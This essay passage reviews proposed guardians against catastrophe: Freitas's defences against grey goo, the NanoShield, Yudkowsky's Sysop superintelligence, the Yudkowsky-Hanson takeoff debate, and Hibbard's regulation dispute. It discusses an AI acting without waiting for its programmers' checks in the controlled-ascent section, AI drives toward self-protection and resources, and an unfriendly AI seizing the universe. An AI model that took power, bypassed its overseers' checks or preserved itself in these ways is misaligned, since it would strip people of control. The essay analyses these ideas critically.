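Replicators could also multiply using nonliving matter and attack the biosphere later. In one of three such cases that Freitas examines, machines feeding on methane on the seabed would warm the water, and he expects existing instruments to detect them before they had used a billionth of the ocean's carbon. In another, solar-powered machines on bare rock would need about 2.6 years to match the mass of all life on land.

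Airborne replicators would leave much less time to respond. Freitas describes solar-powered dust that builds copies of itself from the carbon dioxide, water vapour and nitrogen in the air. Starting from one machine, and ignoring the time needed to spread, it could blot out the sun in two days. Present instruments would detect it when it blocked about 1% of the sunlight, some 3.5 hours before full darkness.

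He proposes catching the dust with a net. A million launch sites, about one per town, would each send up 88 kilograms of machines that cannot replicate. Together, the machines would spread the net around the whole Earth and let it sink through the air. One sweep would take about 24 hours, so the sky would go dark before the first sweep ended.

Freitas is still optimistic, because the dust would then shade itself and stop multiplying exponentially. It would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air, during which the defenders could catch up. Monitors as sensitive as those in microchip factories might also lengthen the warning from 3.5 hours to about 14 hours. But this requires 88,000 tonnes of defensive machines to be in place before anyone has seen an attack, and a way to let insects and birds through the net.

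### Attackers that hide before they strike

The heat calculation assumes that the replicators would turn the biosphere into copies of themselves. Someone who only wanted to kill could use what Freitas calls a build/destroy strategy. The machines would first multiply quietly to a modest number, then stop copying themselves and only destroy.

In Kurzweil's similar worst case, replicators would first spread unnoticed throughout the biosphere, using one in a thousand trillion of its carbon atoms. They would then multiply in place and destroy the biosphere in about 90 minutes. By Freitas's figures, the hidden population would contain about a kilogram of carbon, far too little for any satellite to detect.

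The 90-minute figure is hard to reconcile with the heat limit. At 100 MJ per kilogram, converting the biosphere would take about 12 days even if the Earth heated to the boiling point of water. The longer time is not reassuring, since people would die long before the Earth got that hot. Staying within the limit preserves the biomass that the replicators consume, so an attacker who didn't care about preserving it could exceed the limit.

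Freitas thinks defenders have three advantages while the attackers are still multiplying. They can build up large numbers in advance, they don't have to reproduce while they fight, and it takes less effort to wreck a complex machine than to build one. Once the attackers switch to destruction, only the first advantage still applies in full.

Freitas also gives a simple rule for the mass of defenders needed to hold a growing population of attackers steady. It must be at least the attackers' mass multiplied by *d*/*r*, where *d* is the time a defender needs to find and disable one attacker and *r* is the time an attacker needs to copy itself. If *r* is 100 seconds and *d* is 10 seconds, the defenders need a tenth of the attackers' mass. If the attackers hide so well that *d* rises to 1,000 seconds, the defenders need ten times the attackers' mass. Freitas expects *d* to be much smaller than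 *r*, but *d* includes the search, which a clever attacker would try hardest to prolong.

Early detection therefore requires extraordinary surveillance. Visiting every plant, animal and fungal cell once a year would take about 10²¹ monitors. They would fill only 1,000 cubic metres and use about 10 gigawatts, a thousandth of the power people generated in 2000. Freitas also imagines about 100 billion monitors inside each person, enough to check every cell daily.

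On these figures, the monitors would need few physical resources. Deploying them would still be enormously difficult politically, because anyone who refused them would give attackers a place to hide. People would have to accept machines inside their bodies, run by an authority they might not trust, to guard against a weapon that nobody has built. The monitors would also have to act without human approval. Freitas calculates that they would find a milligram of attackers in a redwood tree within about a tenth of a second, which is too fast for a person to check the decision.

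### Bans and the NanoShield

In 2000, Freitas recommended preventive measures as well as defences. The first was an immediate international moratorium on building artificial life in non-biological hardware, by which he meant replicators that forage for themselves. Computer simulations could continue. He also called for continuous infrared satellite surveillance of the Earth's surface and a long research programme on defences, including ways to tell friend from foe.

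The moratorium is a narrow form of what Joy wanted, so the two men disagreed mostly about how much to give up. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, argues that a ban on the whole field would fail and would mainly stop responsible groups from developing defences. History gives his first point some support, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme. Freitas would instead regulate each product by its danger, as governments already do with aircraft, from paper planes to intercontinental missiles.

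Joy rejected the shield in a late 2000 reply to Freitas, calling any such defence "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it". By 2003 he accepted that development of the technologies wouldn't stop on its own and wanted "to give the good guys a head start". He had changed his mind about relinquishment, but this didn't answer the autoimmune objection.

The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, started its own shield programme. Michael Vassar and Freitas wrote its NanoShield proposal in 2006, arguing that a planet cannot rely on the immune system's method of sacrificing individuals, because there is no spare biosphere.

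In *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008), Lifeboat Foundation spokesperson Philippe Van Nedervelde said the foundation would not soon be paying for "massive utility fog curtains or orbiting laser platforms". The fund's first goal was a $30,000 theoretical study by Freitas. The foundation also proposes bunkers large enough for children to grow up in, in case the NanoShield fails. The NanoShield is best understood as a research agenda, and nobody has tested whether its defences would work.

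### How likely the replicators are

The fund wanted to support a study of whether the threat could exist at all. In *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship"*, Freitas reports that building diamond atom by atom looked extremely reliable in his simulations at about −193°C, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. At room temperature, unwanted reactions began to compete with several of the steps. A wrongly bonded atom could ruin the whole machine, because each step depends on the ones before it.

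By a rough calculation, a replicator that must place 70 million atoms correctly needs an error rate of about one in 100 million to have an even chance of making a perfect copy. At one error in 10 million, fewer than one attempt in 1,000 would succeed, and most machines would probably wear out before they reproduced.

A desktop factory could avoid the problem by refrigerating the small space where it places atoms. A microscopic machine operating in soil could not do this, and it would also have no room for thorough error-checking. If Freitas is right, useful molecular manufacturing would still be possible even though the most frightening replicators could not be built.

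Freitas's evidence was preliminary and concerned diamond. The proofreading enzymes in living cells show that heat does not rule out accurate replication in general. A replicator made of softer materials, more like those in living cells, might not be subject to his limit.

Drexler's later preference for desktop factories also reduces the threat. In their 2004 paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, he and Chris Phoenix argued that such a factory need not be able to move about, live off natural resources or mutate. Phoenix's Center for Responsible Nanotechnology listed five abilities that a free-living replicator would need in one tiny package:

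- moving through the environment
- a shell to keep out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light
- a complete set of instructions and a computer to read them
- a metabolism that breaks down whatever it finds
- the means to build a copy

A nanofactory's fabricators have only the last of these five abilities, and they stop working when unplugged. The Center concluded that molecular manufacturing carried no risk of creating grey goo by accident, though somebody might still combine all five on purpose, perhaps for blackmail. Phoenix and Drexler wanted governments to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine.

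Kurzweil (2006) accepted that manufacturing does not require self-replication in the open, but said that replication is still hidden within the system and that grey goo remains possible. He also suspected that the Foresight Institute's move away from replicators was largely political. The institute did have a motive to calm public fears, but that motive doesn't affect whether a factory cut off from its power supply could spread in the wild. The engineering argument against the risk of accidents is good, but it is much weaker against sabotage or deliberate misuse.

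The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, rejected the idea of an assembler. In *Scientific American* in 2001 he gave two reasons, which became known as "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". He argued that a machine would have to hold many atoms at once to control a reaction, and that there isn't room for that many manipulators. The atoms would also stick to the manipulators and not come off.

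Drexler answered that an assembler, like a ribosome, needs no such fingers. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, which limits what they can make. He asked what chemistry an assembler would use instead if it worked without water. Drexler replied that rigid machinery could guide reactions by controlling where the molecules meet.

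Smalley described Drexler's proposal poorly when he pictured machines handling atoms with fingers. No one yet knows whether a machine could build diamond or metal as reliably as ribosomes build protein, and only an experiment could settle the question.

Laboratories have made limited progress. Physicists have moved individual atoms with scanning probe microscopes since 1989, and have used them to make a working transistor from a single phosphorus atom in silicon. But the microscopes are far larger than what they build, and none can make another microscope, so there is currently nothing for an active shield to defend against.

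### Unstable balances and the leading force

Phoenix and Drexler thought ordinary weapons were a greater danger than runaway replicators because they would be easier to build and attract more money. They recommended treating the problem as one of military competition and arms control. The physicist Mark Gubrud had already done so in "Nanotechnology and International Security", a paper for a Foresight Institute conference in November 1997.

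Gubrud argued that molecular manufacturing would make military balances unstable. Today a country takes years to build a large arsenal, so its rivals can watch and respond. Factories that can build more factories could expand production exponentially, so a small lead might quickly become a decisive one. Each side would then have a reason to strike before the other pulled ahead.

If two countries can each double their military output every day and one starts a week earlier, that country will have 128 times the output of the other for as long as both keep doubling. When the leader runs short of energy, materials or land, its rival begins to catch up. Because the advantage may be brief, the leader is under pressure to use it.

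This supports Drexler's belief that a leading force could gain overwhelming strength, but it also gives rivals more reason to deny that force its year of undisturbed work. Rivals might also misread the shield, since a stockpile of 88,000 tonnes of flying nanomachines with a million launch sites would look much like preparation for war, and its owner's assurances would be hard to check.

Drexler's answer was to let rivals inspect the design. Inspection could show that the current machines only catch dust, but it is a less convincing guarantee about later ones, because the same factories could produce weapons within days.

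### Which objections apply to other guardians

The calculations about waste heat, the size of the dragnet and the reliability of diamond chemistry matter only for nanotechnology. If Smalley was right, they serve no purpose, because there would be no diamond replicators to stop. Freitas's most reassuring result, that replicators eating the biosphere must give off heat, does not help against a dangerous AI, which could run in a data centre that gives off no more heat than one doing harmless work. A guardian would need to know what the computers were doing, which requires more intrusive inspection than a thermal camera in orbit.

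Joy's objection applies to any automated guardian that must tell threats from harmless activity. A system that blocks attacks on software, for example, can shut down a hospital's computers by mistake. The damage depends on how many systems share the fault and how quickly someone can reverse the decision. A guardian that acts too fast for people to review its decisions has to be right about more things in advance.

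Hidden preparation is also a general problem, because any attacker who knows what the guardian looks for will try to stay below its detection threshold until the last moment. Lowering the threshold requires more surveillance and causes more false alarms. Gubrud's argument is at least as general, since it applies to any technology in which a small lead can quickly grow into a large one. Any guardian that depends on such a lead gives rivals a reason to attack its builders before it is finished.

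## Yudkowsky's Sysop scenario: one superintelligence as the operating system of inhabited space

The Sysop (short for "system operator") would block coercion of every kind, a far wider task than that of Drexler's shield, which would seek out one kind of machine and otherwise leave people alone. Yudkowsky describes it in section 5.9 of *Creating Friendly AI* as "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". In *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blogger recalls hearing him propose the idea to an audience of five at a Foresight Institute conference in about 2001.

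### The Transition Guide

The scenario begins with a "seed AI", an AI that can understand and improve its own design. If its goals are Friendly and it passes the human level, Yudkowsky calls it a "Transition Guide", because it would lead humanity into a world with superintelligence.

The Guide would then acquire advanced material technology, which Yudkowsky thought was fairly close even in 2001. He argued that an AI that had worked out how proteins fold could design molecular machines, order the DNA from one commercial laboratory and have another turn it into protein. He wrote that the ability to solve protein folding "suffices" for nanotechnology. Later events count against this, since AI systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold now predict the shapes of most proteins well, but nobody has built an assembler with their help. Designing a working machine is harder than predicting a shape,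 so a much more capable AI might still succeed.

The Guide must first decide whether to seek such power at all. Yudkowsky saw no good reason why it should not "race at maximum speed" to superintelligence and the greatest material power it could get, but only if power corrupts humans alone.

The programmers would have some chance to correct the AI as it improved itself, but they would have to do so early. Elsewhere in the same document, Yudkowsky proposed a "controlled ascent", in which the AI counts the improvements it makes to itself. If it normally made 1,000 a day, it would stop improving itself and call the programmers after 50,000 unchecked improvements, and shut down at 51,000. This safeguard works only while the AI is too limited to notice it or agrees with the reason for it. Once the AI could predict whatever the programmers would say, Yudkowsky expected it to act on the prediction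 instead of waiting for them. He also thought nobody could justify delaying it permanently.

The public would have almost no part in the decision. Unless society had become used to the idea of superintelligence, Yudkowsky wanted any project in a fast takeoff to call the Singularity Institute's specialist on Friendliness. He did not want the specialist to tell anyone else, not even him, because he feared a worldwide panic. Secrecy might well prevent a panic, but people would then learn about the superintelligence only after it was in charge.

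### A six-billionth of the solar system

In Yudkowsky's scenario, once the Guide had nanotechnology, it would build the Sysop or become it, and the Sysop would sweep the Earth with microscopic machines. It would then offer everyone the same choice, regardless of money. People could upload, moving their minds from their brains to computer hardware, and each receive a six-billionth of the solar system, since about six billion people were alive at the time. They could also stay on Earth, or stay for a while to think about it.

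Everything in the solar system apart from the Sun has a mass of roughly 2.7 × 10²⁷ kilograms, so each person's share would have about the mass of a rocky asteroid 70 kilometres across. Including the Sun would make each share about 750 times larger.

Yudkowsky thought it would be fair to leave the whole Earth to the people who stayed if their share of humanity was at least as large as Earth's share of the solar system's mass. That would take about 18,000 people if the Sun is counted, or about 13 million if it is not.

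Uploads could copy themselves very quickly, which makes equal shares a problem. If the Sysop divided everything again each time someone new appeared, a person who doubled 33 times would outnumber the other six billion and hold more than half of the solar system. Yudkowsky proposes dividing it once and tracking ownership after that. Anyone creating a new person would have to give that person a minimum amount of matter, energy and computing power.

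### Coercion as an illegal operation

On an ordinary computer, a program usually can't write directly to the disk or to another program's memory. It sends a request to the operating system, which checks whether the program has permission and returns an error if it doesn't. The Sysop would control people's access to matter in the same way. In Yudkowsky's example, a man can do whatever he wants with any matter he controls, but if he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at your house, he gets an "illegal operation" error and the laser never forms. Yudkowsky warns that this picture is childishly human, and offers it mainly to show that unlimited power need not be intrusive.

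Under the Sysop, any attempt to commit a crime would fail. The Sysop would do whatever people asked, including making them superintelligent, as long as the request broke no rule. It would refuse to kill someone else, to give anyone more than their share, or to upload a person against their will. Communities could run their own systems of rules on top of the Sysop's, which Yudkowsky calls "Sysop skins". If one of these allowed its members to create and abuse another mind, the Sysop would step in.

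The Sysop would have to recognise coercion in any arrangement of matter, whereas an ordinary operating system checks a short list of permissions that programmers have defined exactly. A laser pointing at a house would be easy to recognise, but Yudkowsky also expects the Sysop to stop people on Earth from creating an AI on a home computer in order to torment it, which would require knowing what every computer was running. The Sysop would therefore have to monitor everyone, even though it might never interfere with most people.

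People could stay on Earth and turn down both an upload and a share of the solar system, but they could not opt out of the Sysop's protection. It would keep a presence on Earth, "utterly unobtrusive, one hopes".

The Sysop also needs a far larger capability share than an active shield does. It controls access to all matter, so its share is close to 100%, and the people under it could not overrule it even if they all agreed.

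### The ace of spades

Yudkowsky argues against the alternative by discussing Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. Most of its people are uploads who live in "polises", computers perhaps a few metres across that hold trillions of minds or more. The polises are independent and at peace, but Yudkowsky objects that Egan never explains why. Being free, rich and immortal might satisfy nearly everyone, but one aggressor is enough to start a war.

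Yudkowsky imagines each new superintelligence founding a polis with its own idea of Friendliness. Most are good, and a few are evil but keep to themselves. Eventually an evil one attacks, which he compares to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up.

Yudkowsky gives no probabilities. If each new superintelligence has the same independent chance *p* of being an unstoppable aggressor, the chance that *n* of them include no such aggressor is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

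| Number of superintelligences | Chance of no aggressor if *p* is 1% | Chance of no aggressor if *p* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 69 | 50% | 93% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

Making each AI ten times safer allows only about ten times as many AIs at the same overall risk. If the number keeps growing and the risk per AI never falls, an aggressor will almost certainly emerge eventually.

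This comparison assumes that one dangerously flawed AI is enough to cause disaster. If a Sysop and each independent AI had a 1% chance of such a flaw, the world would have a 99% chance of avoiding disaster with the Sysop, compared with 37% with 100 independent AIs. The Sysop would remain safer than the 100 AIs until its own chance of a flaw reached about 63%. With only ten independent AIs, that threshold falls to just under 10%.

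That chance could easily be high. The builders would be doing something for the first time, possibly in a hurry, and they could not try again. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky describes looking back in late 2002 at the AI proposals he had made in 1997. He also tells the story of a developer who exclaimed that his carelessness had almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky now calls for a global ban on superintelligence, which suggests that he thinks the chance of a flawed one is very high.

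The damage also differs between the two cases. In Yudkowsky's version, the aggressor takes everyone who isn't already behind the impregnable defences of an existing superintelligence. If nine-tenths of people are protected when it arrives, a 63% chance of losing the remaining tenth is an expected loss of 6.3% of humanity. A Sysop with more than a 6.3% chance of destroying everyone would therefore be worse on that measure.

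The calculation also assumes that the AIs fail independently. If every builder copied the same design, there would be closer to a 99% chance that all 100 AIs were safe and a 1% chance that all were dangerous.

Cooperation among the established AIs changes the result even more. Suppose together they could stop 99 of every 100 aggressors. The risk from each newcomer would fall from 1% to 0.01%, and the chance of getting safely through 100 newcomers would rise from 37% to 99%, the same as for a Sysop with a 1% chance of a flaw. If they could stop only half, the chance would be 61%.

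The first few AIs would arrive before any such alliance existed. If the first ten faced no opposition and the other 90 faced an alliance that stopped 99 aggressors in 100, the chance of avoiding disaster would be about 90%. Nearly all the remaining danger would come from the first ten. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore most convincing for the early period, and for a world in which a newcomer can outgrow all the established AIs combined.

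### The society that nobody could enter

Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether attack or defence would win at the limits of technology. If defence won, each polis would be safe from the others, but he thinks this would be the worse outcome. A ruling class could found a polis, create trillions of conscious beings and torture them, and nobody outside could stop them.

This "hell polis" is more troubling than an ordinary tyranny because of the numbers involved. One polis with a trillion prisoners would hold about 170 times as many people as were alive in 2001. It would only need to be left alone, not to win wars. And if 99.9% of 10,000 polises were decent, about ten would not be.

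The two arguments leave room for a middle case between attack being so easy that an aggressor eventually conquers the rest and defence being so easy that the torturers are safe. Suppose that breaking into a polis takes ten times the defender's strength. No single polis among 100 equals could conquer another, but any ten acting together could free the prisoners of an eleventh. Ten polises could also gang up on an innocent neighbour, so the arrangement would need rules about when to intervene and some way to keep the ten honest. It would also fail if one polis grew much faster than the others.

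The neighbours would also have to know that the prisoners exist. A polis a few metres across could hide its victims from everyone except an inspector who could read its computers. The Sysop avoids this problem because every polis runs on top of it. Under other arrangements, societies would have to accept inspection before their defences became too strong to breach.

### A prediction that could change

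Yudkowsky called the Sysop a "subgoal", something an AI would pursue only because it expected good results from it, and he did not want anyone to program an AI to become one. He thought a Friendly AI would probably choose to become a Sysop because of two problems, the aggressor and the torturing society. If neither problem were real, or a Sysop wouldn't solve them, there would be no reason to have one.

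He lists four claims that would lead a Friendly AI to set up several independent civilisations instead:

- nobody can trust any single entity with power
- putting all the eggs in one basket is unsafe
- imposing any one underlying moral rule on everyone is wrong, even if it is this rule
- people who simply hate Sysops would suffer more under one than the victims of torturing societies would suffer without one

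He calls all of these factual statements. The third is plainly a moral claim, and the fourth depends on how much one person's frustration should count against another's torture. The facts behind the second include the chance that the Sysop itself is flawed. The AI would have to estimate that chance itself, and a flaw in its reasoning might also distort the estimate.

Treating the Sysop as a prediction means the programmers don't have to get the politics of the far future right in advance. It also lets the AI decide whether humanity should have one government or many, and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard soon criticised this gap in accountability. In 2004 Yudkowsky revised the AI's goal to "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

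### Whether power corrupts minds in general

Yudkowsky's argument for letting an AI gather so much power is evolutionary. Humans inherited a tendency to abuse power because doing so often helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but an AI has no such ancestry. The Alignment Forum's summary of the document gives retaliation as a similar case. An AI under attack might never think of hitting back, because retaliation is a complex adaptation of particular animals that an AI would lack unless someone programmed it in.

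This is a good answer to the worry that a ruler with decent goals will acquire worse ones once in power, but not to the worry that an AI will seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Goertzel's *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* summarizes Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that any advanced AI would very likely want to protect itself and acquire resources. Neither drive depends on an evolved love of power.

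Yudkowsky came to make much the same point. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which he argued about AI with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in late 2008. In one exchange, Yudkowsky imagines an unfriendly AI that has nanotechnology when nobody else does. By its own measure of value, trading with humans is worth 10 and taking over the universe is worth 1,000, so it takes over. Power did not corrupt the AI, because it had the wrong goal before it had any power.

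The evolutionary argument therefore supports trusting a Friendly AI with power, but not a flawed one. It is also weaker for AI systems that learn from people. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI whose builders deliberately designed its goals, whereas today's leading systems learn largely from human writing. Much of that writing expresses or excuses ambition and revenge, so these systems could pick up tendencies that nobody chose to give them. The premise also remains untested, because nobody has yet observed a nonhuman mind with great power over others.

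### Could one project outgrow the world?

A Transition Guide can install a Sysop only if it gets far ahead of everyone else before they can stop it. Yudkowsky thought this was likely. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of the predictions in his debate with Hanson, quotes his definition of "FOOM" as a fast and local jump in an AI's capability. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, and the jump would leave the AI far smarter than anything else around.

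Hanson expected progress to be gradual and shared. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his view that many people improve many technologies over decades, building on one another's inventions, as when mechanical gears led to steam engines and then to railways.

In the debate, Hanson asks readers to imagine UberTool, a company that develops tools to help it make better tools. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson says Douglas Engelbart came fairly close to trying this. Engelbart understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computers, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals in San Francisco. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up. Hanson concludes that a few great insights are not enough,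 because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community.

Engelbart's tools made people more productive, but people still had to do the inventing, at human speed. Yudkowsky answered that progress depended on how quickly each improvement fed back into the ability to make the next one. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. An AI that rewrites its own software would feed improvements back much faster than a team with a better text editor. Engelbart's case is therefore weaker evidence against a self-improving AI than against UberTool.

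Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about which historical events were relevant. Hanson chose the rise of farming and industry, which changed the world without putting one group in control, because information leaked and others copied what worked. Yudkowsky chose the origin of life and the arrival of human intelligence, in which the winners left their competitors far behind. Each side has so few examples that the conclusion about whether one group would dominate depends largely on which are chosen.

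Hanson then guessed that Yudkowsky's scenario required an AI to increase its capability by more than 20 orders of magnitude in about a week, which means doubling every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky replied that he expected some years of work to reach a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of growth to reach nanotechnology, and further growth after that. He added that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson also argued that, because the world contains about ten billion people, an AI able to take it over would need roughly ten billion times the capacity of one person.

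| Growth required | Doublings | Time if capability doubles weekly | Time if it doubles monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times (Yudkowsky's low figure for nanotechnology) | 7 | 7 weeks | 7 months |
| 1 million times (his high figure) | 20 | 20 weeks | 20 months |
| 10 billion times (one person to all of humanity) | 33 | 33 weeks | nearly 3 years |
| 10²⁰ times (Hanson's reading of the scenario) | 66 | 15 months | 5½ years |

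The world economy takes roughly two decades to double, so every entry in the table would be extraordinary, but Yudkowsky's low figure is far easier to imagine than the bottom row. Much of the dispute is about whether nanotechnology would be enough to win. The length of a takeoff matters only relative to how long rivals need to notice and respond. Hanson pointed out that if a two-year takeoff became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secret for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard of.

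Yudkowsky expected such fast growth because neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors and because evolution put the brain together haphazardly. He thought that removing distractions and obvious errors alone could speed up the thinking in scientific research a thousandfold. Hanson replied that he could see that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. He also sympathized with Douglas Lenat's conclusion from EURISKO that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. If knowledge matters more than clever design, an AI must gather a great deal of it, and one brilliant rewrite won't put the AI far ahead.

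Some later evidence favours Hanson on this point. In a comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, one reader argues that more computing power accounts for roughly half of the progress even on the estimates most favourable to Yudkowsky, who had expected better algorithms to dominate. A reader's comment is weak evidence, but the point matters for the Sysop because a new algorithm fits in a file and can stay secret for much longer than a large computing centre, which costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide. Rivals can see such centres and build their own, and several companies now compete closely at the frontier.

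Yudkowsky's position also allows for a long period of close competition. He thought that progress in nanotechnology was steep, but that competitors who shared their discoveries could keep any one of them from dominating. He believed that AI contained cliffs, meaning that a project might share everything it knew up to a certain day, then make one more discovery the next day that gave it the option of taking over the world. Years without such a discovery make one somewhat less likely, but can't rule it out.

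### Declaring the plan

Hanson thought talking about such a takeover could itself be dangerous. If people believe the first group to master a technology will win everything, they have reason to stop sharing, race and perhaps attack, even if the belief is false. He said telling the world you are building an AI to take it over sounded like a declaration of total war.

Yudkowsky rejected the description. He said that he had not attacked anyone and that he cooperated with the rest of the world whenever he went to a supermarket. He also wanted an AI that would not favour its builders or their politics. But the danger Hanson described depends on what other people believe, and a project that planned to keep its takeoff secret would have trouble convincing them of its good intentions. The danger is greatest if Hanson was also right about speed, because the project would then provoke its rivals long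 before it could protect itself or anyone else.

Hanson had no objection to singletons in principle. He said it wasn't obvious that people would reject one if they could choose what kind it was. Asked about a ring that would make its owner all-powerful, he said he would take it if someone worse was about to, and would then think very carefully and ask for advice. He approved of Yudkowsky's planning for such a case, but his main complaint was that people would overestimate how likely it was and neglect other futures.

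Yudkowsky proposed a fallback in case no AI could pull far ahead. Uploaded people could set up a "Constitutional operating system" and control its root account, which could change anything, by majority vote. He also mentioned a galactic version that would require 80%. The subjects of such a Sysop could correct it, and it would not depend on anyone winning a race. But a simple majority could use it to oppress everyone else, and under the 80% rule, slightly more than a fifth of voters could block the repeal of a harmful law.

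In 2008 Yudkowsky personally hoped for a superintelligence that would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background and finally vanish when nobody needed it. He refused to program that preference into an AI because he did not think its builders should impose their values on everyone else. A constitutional version would need agreement from the start, which would be hardest to get at the moment of handover. Societies would all have to give up independent control over matter at about the same time, because one that held back could attack those that had already given it up.

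## Who decides what the guardian enforces: Hibbard's objection, extrapolated volition and limited tasks

A Sysop would have enforced its rules on everyone, yet Yudkowsky wanted governments to have no say in building it. He explains why in section 6.2 of *Creating Friendly AI*, where he rejects both regulating AI and banning it.

### Why Yudkowsky rejected regulation

Yudkowsky argued that the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to make an AI Friendly. He thought Congress or a committee would enforce whichever guidelines it found most plausible. Almost every proposal he had heard was for an "unbreakable" restraint like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Legislators who thought this way would see an AI's ability to rewrite itself as a loophole to close, but his whole design depended on that ability.

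He concedes that a review board could help if there were so many leading projects that at least one knew less than the board. The board would improve that project, but it would also impose its ideas on all the better ones.

Enforcement would be difficult too. The Foresight Institute's guidelines for nanotechnology recommend that a replicator encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error scrambles all of it. An inspector could check this fairly easily, but could not confirm in the same way that programmers had been honest with themselves while teaching an AI its goals. Yudkowsky compares such a law to one requiring programmers to write modular code, built from separate, well-defined parts. Programmers who don't understand the idea will write code that only looks modular.

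He also objects on ethical grounds that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" tends to work badly as a social process, because it fails as soon as someone else makes the same claim. This is a fair warning about regulators who are too sure of a theory, and it applies even more strongly to a small team that plans to give a superintelligence control over all matter.

Yudkowsky thought a ban on AI was impossible. He wrote that Joy's call for relinquishment assumed a unity that humanity does not have. Even if most countries banned AI, computing power would keep growing and bring AI within reach of the countries that refused, then of factions, and finally of a lone hacker in a basement. He suggested that anyone who claimed they could halt computing worldwide should first get the world to give up nuclear weapons, as a test.

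### Hibbard's objection and the 2003 exchange

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, thought this neglect of politics was a fundamental error. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) expected individual researchers to have the important ideas but wealthy organisations to own the machines. The most powerful AIs would run on computers that cost $5 billion, and the computers' owners would choose the AIs' values. Corporations would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power.

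Hibbard argued that only a strong public movement could win regulation that made these organisations protect everyone's interests, as the public had already won regulation of cars, household chemicals and pollution. He thought the Singularity Institute's guidelines would not restrain them, because the guidelines left words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" undefined, and an owner could define those words to suit itself.

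Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day, under the subject line "SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis", that "There is nothing to fight over." He wrote that few people want to destroy the world, so the danger was that someone would do it by accident. Anyone who knew how to give an AI chosen values could also give it values that represented the whole species, and he found it hard to believe that such a person would use the skill for anything as "small and mean" as profit or power. Anyone who knew less would only be "fighting over who gets to commit suicide", because their AI would do something they never intended.

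The reply assumes that skill and decency go together. Careless builders might well lose control of their AI, but it is much less likely that every builder skilled enough to keep control would use the AI for everyone's benefit, since excellent engineers have worked for many kinds of government.

Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to Hibbard's different picture of AI, in which AIs improve gradually and together, and an official can tell whether a design is safe by looking at it. Hibbard denied having said that any of this would be easy. He pointed out that officials already judged the safety of nuclear reactors, and that Americans had decided through politics to stop building new ones.

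Later that month, Hibbard quoted Ben Goertzel's view that the dispute was mainly about takeoff speed. Hibbard expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and superintelligence, which would give governments time to act. If a project took off within weeks, regulators might hear of it too late. Yudkowsky had already conceded that AIs unable to improve themselves rapidly might be a matter of "ordinary politics".

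Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would help. On 29 May, Hibbard proposed that any learning machine able to perform more than about 10¹⁵ operations a second must start with human happiness as its only goal. The machine would learn to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language.

To enforce the rule, Hibbard would start with chips, because few factories can make them. Powerful chips would stop working in large clusters unless they had an inspection certificate. Inspectors would join the design teams of licensed projects, and treaties would set up a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). He said he had no practical experience of regulation and expected professionals to improve on his draft.

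His ideas on enforcement have held up better than the rule itself. A single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, now performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision used in AI training. The goal is also risky. In 2004, Yudkowsky warned that an AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard replied in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) that a superintelligence could surely tell a person from a drawing. That ability wouldn't help if training had given the AI a goal that a drawing satisfies.

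Hibbard ended his proposal by calling for the "consent of the governed", through an informed public and elected governments. The same day, Yudkowsky wrote, "There is no divine right of democracy; it does not confer infallibility." He thought Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard saw such remarks as "contempt for the democratic process".

The two men were partly answering different questions. Congress's ignorance is a good reason not to let it write an AI's goals, but not a reason for the public to accept goals they have never seen. Congress could still refuse to approve an AI without knowing how to design one, just as a legislature can refuse to license a nuclear reactor.

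### Coherent extrapolated volition

A year after the exchange, Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that the AI take its goals from humanity as a whole. It would act on what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together, but only where those wishes agreed.

"Volition" is his word for what someone would want with better information or more thought. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so his volition is for box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people. In fact he hates Steve, but he also hopes to outgrow hatred. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the murder, so the AI would not count killing Steve as his volition.

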